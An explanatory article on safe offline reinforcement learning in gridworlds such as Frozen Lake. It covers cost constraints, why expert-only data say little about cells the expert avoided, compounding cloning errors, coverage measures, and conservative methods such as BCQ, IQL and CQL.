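# Safe offline reinforcement learning in gridworlds: learning to avoid unsafe cells from fixed expert data

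## What is the task, and what does "unsafe" mean in a grid?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns to collect as much reward as it can. The agent usually learns by trial and error, which can cause accidents. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed dataset of past runs and tests nothing before it is deployed. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the deployed agent to avoid certain situations. Often the only available runs come from an expert who also avoided those situations.

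Researchers often study the problem in gridworlds, small test environments of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells are unsafe, meaning that the agent must not enter them. A grid is much simpler than a road or a hospital ward, so anyone who knows its rules can compute exactly how well the best possible agent would do and how often a given agent will enter an unsafe cell.

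### Gym Frozen Lake

A standard example is Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, part of a software library of test environments, or Gym Frozen Lake for short. An agent has to cross this map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | ice | hole | ice | hole |
| Row 3 | ice | ice | ice | hole |
| Row 4 | hole | ice | ice | goal |

The state is the agent's situation at one moment, which on this lake is just the cell it stands in. An action is a move left, down, right or up. After each move, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it enters the goal and 0 otherwise, even if it falls into a hole. The episode ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves.

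The ice is slippery, so by default the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. A move against the edge of the map leaves the agent in place. These rules fix the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

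The cell in row 2, column 3, written (2,3), is a corridor with a hole on either side. An agent that aims down, towards the goal, moves down one time in three and slides into a hole the other two. An agent that aims left, at a hole, falls in one time in three and otherwise slides safely up or down. Aiming at the hole therefore halves the risk. Gymnasium also has a setting that turns slipping off, which makes aiming down safe and aiming left a certain fall.

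Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the state and the transition probabilities as well as the direction it points. This means the best action can look odd. At (2,1), with a hole to the right, the best action is to aim left into the wall, because the agent can then only stay put or slide up or down.

### How good, and how safe, is the best policy?

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward received $t$ moves after the first move is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shortest crossing on calm ice takes six moves and scores $0.95^5$, about 0.77.

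The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

An action's Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the places where the agent may land. The *Dynamic Programming* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning solves this equation for the slippery lake at $\gamma = 0.95$. Cell (3,2) has a hole directly above it. Aiming right from there leads with equal probability to (3,3), worth 0.40, to (4,2), worth 0.51, or to the hole, worth 0, so the Q-value is $0.95 \times (0.40 + 0.51 + 0)/3$, or about 0.29. An agent that aims down cannot reach the hole, even though it slides sideways two times in three, and the Q-value of that action is 0.375.

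The default rewards of Gym Frozen Lake don't distinguish falling into a hole from walking about until time runs out, since both earn a total of zero. A fall is bad only because it ends the agent's chance of reaching the goal.

The fall rate is calculated separately and can also be computed exactly on a grid. It is the sum, over all cells, of the expected number of visits to each cell times the chance of falling from it. Using this method, Dive into Deep Learning finds that the best policy falls in 22 percent of episodes, always from the corridor cell (2,3). The policy reaches the goal within the 100-move limit 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 percent in 2,000 simulated episodes. A policy that follows the shortest calm-ice route falls in 96 percent of episodes. About a third of its falls happen from (1,2), a cell off the route that the agent reaches only by slipping.

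The agent can cross with a fall rate below 22 percent. At (1,3), just above the corridor, the best policy aims left, and one time in three the agent slips down into the corridor. If it aims up there instead, it stays in the top row. With that single change and no time limit, the same kind of calculation gives a fall rate of 3/17, or 18 percent, and a success rate of 14/17, the highest of any policy. But the change makes the crossing take longer, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards, so the policy with the highest discounted reward is not the one with the fewest falls.

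Any agent that tries to reach the goal risks falling into a hole. Every action at (2,3) can end in a hole. At (3,3), every action can end either in a hole or in (2,3). At (3,2), the only action that cannot reach a hole can slip into (3,3). Likewise, the only such action at (3,1) can slip into (3,2), and the only one at (2,1) can slip into (3,1). An agent can avoid all risk only by staying in the top row and always choosing up, which means it never reaches the goal.

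### Penalty, cost limit and ban

The agent therefore has at least three defensible ways to behave on the lake: cross quickly and fall 22 percent of the time, cross slowly and fall 18 percent of the time, or stay at the top. Which one counts as "safe" depends on how the researcher specifies the safety requirement.

The simplest way is a penalty. Gymnasium lets the user replace the zero reward for a hole with a negative number, $-k$. If we ignore discounting and the move limit, the careful crossing is worth $14/17 - 3k/17$, and staying in the top row is worth 0. If $k$ is below 14/3, roughly 4.7 times the reward for the goal, the agent should cross and accept an 18 percent fall rate. If $k$ is above it, the agent should never set out. A designer who wants a 5 percent fall rate can't get it by adjusting the penalty, because no value of $k$ makes a policy with that rate the single best choice.

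A cost limit states the number directly. The designer keeps the reward as it is, adds a separate cost, such as 1 for each visit to an unsafe cell, and asks for the most rewarding policy whose expected total cost stays at or below a threshold $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \xi.$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes as one of the most popular formulations. It is popular largely because it is similar to the penalty. If reward and cost have the same discount, the value of "reward plus $\lambda$ times cost" is the value of the reward plus $\lambda$ times the value of the cost, so an algorithm can look for a negative weight $\lambda$ that keeps the cost within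 the limit.

On the lake, again without discounting or a move limit, an optimal policy under a threshold of 0.05 chooses at random before the first move. With probability 0.28 the agent attempts the careful crossing, and otherwise it stays in the top row for good. It falls in 5 percent of episodes and arrives in 23 percent, and no policy within the limit arrives more often. The threshold limits only the average risk over episodes. That may be enough for an insurer, but each crossing the agent attempts is as dangerous as before.

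Expected cost can also differ from the probability of an accident. The two are equal in Gym Frozen Lake because a fall ends the episode. If the agent could instead continue through unsafe cells, a policy that enters one unsafe cell in 10% of episodes would have the same expected cost, 0.1, as a policy that enters ten in 1% of episodes, but it would have an accident ten times as often. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of ever being unsafe are not equivalent. The expected number of unsafe visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one, as Wachi and colleagues note, so a limit on the expected number is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability.

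A ban allows no unsafe visits. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, argue for this kind of requirement during training, because penalties, expected-cost limits and bounded accident probabilities can all let the agent visit unsafe states while it learns. An offline learner meets the requirement trivially, since it takes no actions in the environment during training. Meeting it afterwards is harder, and whether that is possible depends on the dynamics. On calm ice, the ban doesn't lengthen the agent's route, because the six-move route already avoids every hole. On the slippery lake, the ban confines the agent to the top row.

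### Learning from a fixed record

The policy that produced a dataset is called its behaviour policy. It may be a person, a hand-written controller or an earlier learned program, and the learner need not know what rule it followed. Expert data come from a behaviour policy that is competent and avoids unsafe cells. This is a real assumption on the slippery lake, where anyone who crosses often enough will fall. A long record of crossings there without a fall means that somebody has removed the failures, whereas on ice that isn't slippery it would only show that the expert could cross safely.

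The expert may also have information that the learner lacks. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) introduces a different task also called Frozen Lake, referred to here as weak-ice Frozen Lake to distinguish it from Gymnasium's. Its only hazard is a patch of weak ice, placed at random in one of the nine interior cells. The expert knows where the patch is, but the learner sees an image of the lake that does not show it, so the learner can be sure of avoiding the patch only by walking around the edge.

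There are two broad ways to learn from recorded runs. Behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation, treats the recorded actions as correct and adjusts the policy to increase $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each recorded state $s$ and action $a$, without needing rewards. A trajectory generator, which takes imitation further, is a model trained on recorded trajectories to produce new ones.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards as well. In a simple version, for each recorded step in which action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. It repeats this until the estimates converge, and the policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

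Two made-up runs on calm ice show how cloning and Q-learning differ. Run A takes a direct route from the start through (3,1) to (3,3), then turns right into the hole at (3,4). Run B wanders in the top row, comes down the corridor to (3,3), then goes down and right to the goal. The data contain both "right" and "down" at (3,3), so a cloned policy picks each half the time and falls into the hole on half its visits to that cell. Q-learning, with all estimates starting at zero, settles on 0 for "right" and 0.95 for "down", so it goes down. It also passes that value back along run A, so the direct route to (3,3) gets credit even though run A ended in a hole.

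Stanford's course notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning* call this "trajectory stitching" and cite it as a major reason why offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning, which cannot reliably do better than the behaviour policy. How much stitching is possible depends on the dataset's coverage, the extent to which it contains the states the new policy would visit and the actions it would take.

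So the case for using rewards is easy to see when the data include poor runs. It is less obvious when every run is an expert's, but *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) identifies conditions under which offline reinforcement learning still does better than behavioral cloning, and reports significant gains when rewards are sparse or the data source is noisy. Better performance does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, however. In the example, Q-learning gave "right" at (3,3) a low value because run A had recorded the fall, and expert data contain no run like A.

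## Why do expert data say so little about the cells experts avoid?

Suppose that, unlike in the last example, every run in the dataset comes from an expert on calm ice. The expert walks down to (3,1), right to (3,3), down to (4,3) and right to the goal, the same six moves every time. The learner may have thousands of these runs, but none enters (3,4).

### Two lakes, one dataset

The expert could have recorded those runs on either of the lakes below. "Path" marks the cells the expert crossed.

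| Hole lake | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | path | hole | ice | hole |
| Row 3 | path | path | path | hole |
| Row 4 | hole | ice | path | goal |

| Solid lake | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | ice | ice | ice |
| Row 2 | path | hole | ice | hole |
| Row 3 | path | path | path | ice |
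| Row 4 | hole | ice | path | goal |

The lakes differ only at (3,4). The shortest crossing takes six moves on both, so the expert has no reason to change route. The probability of recording a run with states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ and actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ is

$$\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\rho(s_0)$ is the chance of starting in $s_0$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Each factor concerns a cell where the expert stood and a move the expert made there. What lies at (3,4) changes none of them, so the dataset is exactly as probable on one lake as on the other.

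The expert's runs are equally likely whether (3,4) is a hole or solid ice, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds. Somebody who thought a hole three times as likely as solid ice before looking at the runs should still think so after looking at a million of them. An algorithm can't do better, because it computes its policy from the same dataset on either lake. If that policy goes right at (3,3), the agent will fall in on the lake where (3,4) is a hole. Any reason to avoid (3,4) has to come from outside the expert's runs: a map, a rule against entering unfamiliar cells, or recordings of risky behaviour like those that *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses alongside ordinary demonstrations.

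*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar observation about policies. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, every policy that agrees with the expert on the visited states makes the data equally likely, whatever it does elsewhere. So even a learner that knows all the transition probabilities can't tell from the data which action the expert would take in an unvisited state. A learner without those probabilities also doesn't know where any action from that state would lead.

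The argument holds only if the expert behaves the same way on both lakes. If solid ice at (3,4) had opened a much shorter route, an expert trying to finish quickly would have used it, so a detour would be evidence of a hole to anyone who knew the expert's goal. The argument also requires that the ice not be slippery, or that slips can't carry the agent into the cell. On the slippery lake, an agent aiming down at (3,3) often slides right into (3,4), so a long record without such a slide would suggest a hole there to a learner that knew the slipping rule.

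*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows that a learner can learn an unsafe policy from expert runs that are all safe. The learner was given 10,000 expert runs on an 8×8 grid where the agent moves at random 20 percent of the time. Every run reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learner used apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores well, then finds a policy that maximises that reward. The inferred reward was high at the goal, but similar for unsafe cells and their neighbours. The resulting policy had an 82.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6 percent for the expert's own policy.

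The algorithm had the transition probabilities and plenty of runs, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped. When Zhou and Li also specified which cells were unsafe and limited the chance of entering one to 20 percent, the algorithm found a policy with a 19.0 percent chance.

### Does a perfect copy need to know?

A good reply to the two-lakes argument is that a learner that copies the expert exactly never goes to (3,4), so it doesn't matter what is there. If two agents follow the same policy from the same start on the same lake, they have the same chance of falling, even if only one has learned where the holes are.

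An exact copy of the expert is as safe as the expert, which may be less safe than the recorded runs suggest. In Zhou and Li's grid, such a copy would enter an unsafe cell in about a quarter of episodes, although none of its 10,000 training runs enters one.

The reply also depends on the learner staying in the cells the expert visited, and the learner can leave them in at least four ways. First, it can make a copying error, such as picking "right" at (3,3) because its model of the expert is slightly wrong.

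A slip can also take the agent off the expert's route. The expert may know what to do in the cell where the agent lands, but the learner can get this from the data only if a recorded run slipped there too. In the slippery version of Gym's Frozen Lake, (1,2) is such a cell for an agent that follows the shortest route it could take without slipping.

Third, the agent may start somewhere new. If every recorded run begins at (1,1) and the deployed agent begins at (1,4), it makes its first decision in a cell the expert never visited, with a hole directly below.

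The last is an attempt to improve on the expert. A learner looking for a better route has to consider moves the expert didn't make, and it must estimate their value from little or no data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example with a single decision. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and makes up most of the dataset. Each of the other actions gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If one of these appears in the data only once and gave a reward of 1 that time, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will switch to it. This can happen even when more than 90 percent of the dataset is expert choices.

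Exact copying rules out only the first and the last. Even a learner that reproduces every recorded move can fail if it slips or starts in a new cell, because either can put it in a cell with no recorded move.

### How copying errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's expected loss can grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in a compact form. Let an episode last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. If the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs, then

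$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that one mistake can spoil.

Take an episode of 100 steps and a clone that errs with probability 0.001 at each step. The expert pays nothing, but after one wrong move the clone is lost and pays 1 on every step, including that one, until the episode ends. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$. The expected cost is therefore

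$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (101-t)\times 0.001 \times 0.999^{\,t-1} \approx 4.9.$$

With 200 steps, the expected cost is 18.8, almost four times as much as with 100 steps. The bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. A clone reaches the bound if all its mistakes come at the start. For example, if it errs on the first move 10 percent of the time and never again, its average error over 100 steps is 0.001, but its expected cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$.

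For safety, whether the agent falls at all may matter more than how many steps are spoiled. The clone in the example makes at least one wrong move in 9.5 percent of episodes. In general, the chance of leaving the expert's policy is at most $T\epsilon$, so the extra risk of an accident grows at most linearly with the length of the episode, not quadratically. Even so, if every wrong move leads into a hole, a clone that is right 99.9 percent of the time falls in about one episode in ten, although the expert never falls.

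A designer can estimate $\epsilon$ offline by testing the clone on expert runs left out of its training. The consequences of a mistake are harder to estimate because the expert's runs don't show them, and the bound assumes the worst case. The actual consequences are often milder. On calm ice, for example, an agent that first moves right instead of down can still cross in six moves if it has learned the way from (1,2).

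Ross and Bagnell's analysis also covers such recoverable mistakes. If one wrong action followed by the expert's policy adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. This bound helps less in a grid with holes, where $u$ may be as large as $T$ because a step into a hole can ruin the rest of the episode. The bound also requires $\epsilon$ to be the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues keep that rate low with DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner, collects the expert's choice of action in the states it reaches, and adds those choices to the dataset. An offline learner can't use DAgger because it can't query the expert.

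Any algorithm that learns from expert runs alone can have the same quadratic growth in loss as cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Ross and Bagnell's example didn't show this, because cloning solves it perfectly from a single expert run. They constructed harder environments, in which nearly every action except the expert's leads to a bad state with no exit. With $|S|$ states and $N$ expert runs, any learner can face a loss of order $|S|T^2/N$, and cloning a deterministic expert does no worse than that.

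Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding an assumption. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert's rule to change from step to step, so seeing its move in a cell at step 3 doesn't help at step 30. Foster and colleagues consider a deterministic expert that uses the same rule at every step, and a learner that chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. If the learner maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, its loss after $n$ runs is at most of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode. With a reward of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $T$, so this bound grows linearly with $T$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they scaled the reward so that the total did not grow with episode length, and longer episodes did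 not make the clone worse.

If an accident counts only once per episode, $R = 1$, so this bound on the extra accident risk doesn't grow with $T$. Gym Frozen Lake has 11 cells where the agent must choose among four moves, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 15. The extra risk is then at most $15/n$, up to a constant factor. This supports the reply, because with enough runs a clone becomes almost as safe as the expert without learning where the holes are. But the runs must be a fair sample of what the expert does, including any falls, and the agent must start from the same cells and slip with the same probabilities.

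### What does the record cover?

The guarantees for offline reinforcement learning depend on coverage, and researchers have a standard way to measure it. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of that state and action in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the single-policy concentrability $C^\pi$ as the smallest number for which

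$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

$C^*$ is the value for the best policy. If the best policy produced all the data, the two shares are equal and $C^* = 1$. If 90 percent of the data come from that policy and the rest from elsewhere, $C^*$ is at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. For a policy that sometimes goes right at (3,3), no finite value is large enough, because that move has a positive share under the policy but a share of zero in the expert's data.

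Many older results assume uniform coverage, which requires a bounded ratio for every possible policy. On a lake with holes, some policies lead the agent into the holes, so a dataset with uniform coverage must contain falls into every hole the agent can reach. Such data would be too dangerous to collect from a real expert on real ice. Single-policy concentrability requires only that the data cover one good policy, and expert data can satisfy it.

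Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a pessimistic algorithm, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each action. The penalty is larger where there are fewer data. For data of mixed quality, the algorithm's shortfall against the best policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. For data that are almost entirely an expert's, it shrinks much faster, like $1/N$. The algorithm does not require the user to specify the kind of data in advance.

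Expert-only data let a learner approach the expert's performance and evaluate other policies that keep to the recorded states and actions. The learner can't use them to estimate how often a policy that leaves the route would fall, or to establish that a shortcut is safe. A pessimistic learner therefore treats both lakes as the hole lake. The algorithm's designer built in this caution, and on the solid lake it may keep the agent from taking a good route.

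### When do rewards help?

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* proves that when $C^* = 1$, for any offline algorithm there is an environment where its expected shortfall is at least of order $|S|H/N$, even if no episode can earn more than 1 in total. Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount. Cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. All of its loss comes from states missing from the dataset, where a reward-based learner also has to guess.

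Rewards help more when the data differ slightly from what the deployed agent will need and the environment has few critical states. A state is critical if only a few of its actions are nearly as good as the best one. A state in a wide tunnel isn't critical, because many directions lead to the far end, but at a narrow doorway the agent has to take a particular action. A behavioral cloning agent tries to reproduce the expert's exact choice everywhere, even where it hardly matters. An agent that learns from rewards can take any good action in the tunnel and needs to be precise only at the doorway.

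Under the theorem behind this intuition, offline reinforcement learning does at least as well as cloning if the agent spends no more than about one step per episode in critical states. But the theorem also makes the strong assumption that the dataset contains every action in every state some minimum number of times. In a grid with unsafe cells, those actions include the steps into unsafe cells that an expert's runs leave out.

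The accompanying gridworld experiments are closer to this problem. They use 10×10 grids with walls and lava, a reward of 1 at the goal, and a 10 percent chance that the agent moves in a direction it did not choose. The first grid has one critical state per run, a gap in a wall where a wrong move leads into lava. The second has three critical states per run, and in the third grid, called Cliffwalk, every state is critical. Cloning did best when the data came from the best policy and the starting cells were the same in training and testing. Offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning when the recorded runs began from different cells than the test runs, even though the same expert produced the data. Its advantage also grew as the experimenters replaced more of the expert data with random behaviour.

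Varied starting points also helped in a larger task, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a medium-sized maze. With expert runs from one starting point, cloning succeeded 53.2 percent of the time and a carefully tuned pessimistic method 55.9 percent, a difference within the error margins. With runs from many starting points, cloning succeeded 55.2 percent of the time and the tuned pessimistic method 67.0 percent. Without the tuning, the pessimistic method stayed near 20 percent on both datasets.

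None of these results measures accidents separately. The lava grids, like Gym Frozen Lake, give an accident the same score as a failure to reach the goal, so a higher average score could mean fewer accidents or just less wandering. The theory is also weakest in grids where safety matters most, such as Cliffwalk. One wrong move anywhere in such a grid is fatal, so every choice matters, and the argument from critical states gives no reason to expect an agent that learns from rewards to do better than one that copies the expert well.

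### An expert who ignored the slipping

So far, we have assumed that the expert is competent in the environment where the learner will act. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when it isn't. They built a continuous version of Frozen Lake that differs from both Gym Frozen Lake and weak-ice Frozen Lake. The agent is a point mass that steers by choosing its acceleration. Holes make up 32.9 percent of the lake's 36×36 cells, and barriers with alternating gaps force the agent along a winding route of 123 cells with 25 turns. With probability 0.3, a slip rotates the chosen acceleration by a quarter turn. The only reward is at the goal, and entering a hole ends the episode.

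The expert in this experiment is a program that finds the shortest path on the map and steers along it. It has the holes' locations but doesn't account for slipping, and its path passes close to their corners. It never reaches the goal. Affinita and colleagues cloned this expert, then trained the clone further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that tries out the current policy and makes more rewarding actions more likely. The trained clone still followed a route that ended in a hole, and its success rate was 0 percent. PPO without the expert also never reached the goal, so it never received a reward to learn from.

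Their own method reached the goal in 98.5 percent of episodes, compared with 27.6 and 3.7 percent for two other methods that use the expert during training. In their method, the expert and the learner take turns controlling the agent for blocks of many steps. The learner imitates the expert in the expert's blocks and learns from reward in its own, and the expert's share of control falls to zero as the learner improves. The learner kept the expert's general route but learned to stay away from the holes.

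The reinforcement learning here is online. Every method had a budget of 20 million steps in the simulator, with no limit on falls into holes, so the 98.5 percent shows what trial and error can add to a bad expert's advice. A learner restricted to this expert's recorded runs would have many examples of falls, unlike a learner with a competent expert's data, but no run that reached the goal. Since the only reward is at the goal, Q-learning that started from zero would value every recorded action at zero, including those that led to falls.

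## Do offline value-learning methods stay out of unseen cells?

The arbitrary initial Q-values can affect whether Q-learning keeps to an expert's route. For example, with the default rewards of Gym Frozen Lake and $\gamma = 0.95$, the expert on calm ice makes the same six moves every time, so the data contain one action in each of six cells. Q-learning never updates the other three actions in those cells, so they keep their initial Q-values.

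### How an untried action gets a high value

Suppose every estimate starts at 0. At (4,3), the last cell before the goal, the recorded action "right" earns a reward of 1, so its Q-value moves to 1. At (3,3), the recorded action "down" leads to (4,3), and its target is 0.95 times the highest Q-value there, or 0.95. Value passes back along the route this way until "down" at the start reaches 0.77. Every untried action still has a value of 0, so an agent that picks the highest Q-value repeats the expert's route.

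Now suppose every estimate starts at 2. The estimate for "right" at (4,3) still moves to 1, but the three untried actions there stay at 2. The highest Q-value at (4,3) is therefore 2, so the target for "down" at (3,3) is 1.9. The same thing happens in every earlier cell. In all six cells the agent prefers an untried action, and further training on the same data doesn't change this. At (3,3), one of the untried actions leads into the hole at (3,4).

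*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a general version of this. Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a slightly different environment, where recorded actions lead to the recorded outcomes and any untried action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial Q-value. The paper uses the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that a learner gives to unfamiliar actions.

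Starting at zero solves the problem on this small lake. Larger tasks need a neural network, which has no separate entry for each action and estimates the value of an untried action from similar recorded ones. On the expert's route, "right" is worth about 0.90 at (3,2) and 1 at (4,3). If the network averaged these two values to estimate "right" at (3,3), it would get 0.951, just above the 0.95 for "down", and the agent would walk into the hole.

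Such errors can make a value too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors the values that are too high and passes them back to earlier cells. An offline learner never tries the overvalued action, so it doesn't discover the error as an agent learning by trial and error would.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on a million recorded steps of an expert controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The learner soon chose actions the expert didn't take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports similar failures for another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. On expert data from three simulated robots, it scored −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Behaviour cloning scored 107, 109 and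 126. *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main problem for offline methods to overcome.

### Using only recorded actions

One remedy is to leave untried actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning uses the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The agent also chooses only among recorded actions. On the expert's route, "right" is then the only candidate at (4,3), so the starting values no longer matter.

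If actions are deterministic and the data consist of whole trajectories, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. If the data contain only one expert route, there is only one such policy, so the result is the same as cloning. The guarantee fails on slippery ice because the agent can slide into a cell with no recorded actions, where the rule has nothing to choose from.

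For larger tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues built a version called BCQ. A generative model proposes actions that resemble the recorded ones, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest Q-value. How far BCQ strays from the data depends on the number of proposals and how freely it can adjust them. It behaves like cloning with a single unaltered proposal, but approaches ordinary Q-learning with very many adjustable ones. In tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, although cloning did best on pure expert data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to tasks with a small set of possible actions, as in a grid.

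Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids untried actions without a model that proposes recorded ones. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second function, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in a state. The two functions minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big] \ \text{ with } u = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

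The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. For example, suppose the data at (3,3) contain "right", which enters the hole and is worth 0, as often as "down", which is worth 0.95. Then $V$ is $0.95\tau$, which is 0.475 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.855 at $\tau = 0.9$.

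On slippery ice, the separate $V$ keeps IQL from valuing a dangerous action by its luckiest slide, as it would if it favoured high outcomes directly. IQL averages over slides in $Q$ and favours high values only when it compares actions.

IQL then clones the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$ so that better actions count for more. With $\beta = 3$, "down" in the example gets about 17 times the weight of "right". The policy still goes right about 5 percent of the time, because it gives some probability to every recorded action, including any that led to a fall.

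### Lowering the value of everything else

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, keeps untried actions in the maximum but pushes their values down. Kumar and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual Q-learning target, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the data, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm pushes down all Q-values, the highest ones most. The next term pushes recorded actions back up, and the last keeps them close to their targets. In a table, nothing holds up the value of an untried action, so it keeps sinking whether the action leads to a hole or to solid ice.

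Kumar and colleagues show that an idealised version of CQL maximises the return estimated from the data minus a multiple of

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

averaged over the states the policy visits. This grows without limit as the policy puts weight on actions that are ever rarer in the data, so CQL also pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy. They prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. This is a bound on reward, however, and says nothing directly about how often the agent falls.

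CQL is an example of pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions the data do not support. A more direct version is the penalty for thin data that Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract. In pessimistic value iteration, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, the estimate at each step is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \hat P\hat V(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of what follows, and $\Gamma$ is the penalty. The penalty also lowers the estimated value of earlier cells, so a well-recorded action loses value if it tends to lead to unrecorded actions a few moves later.

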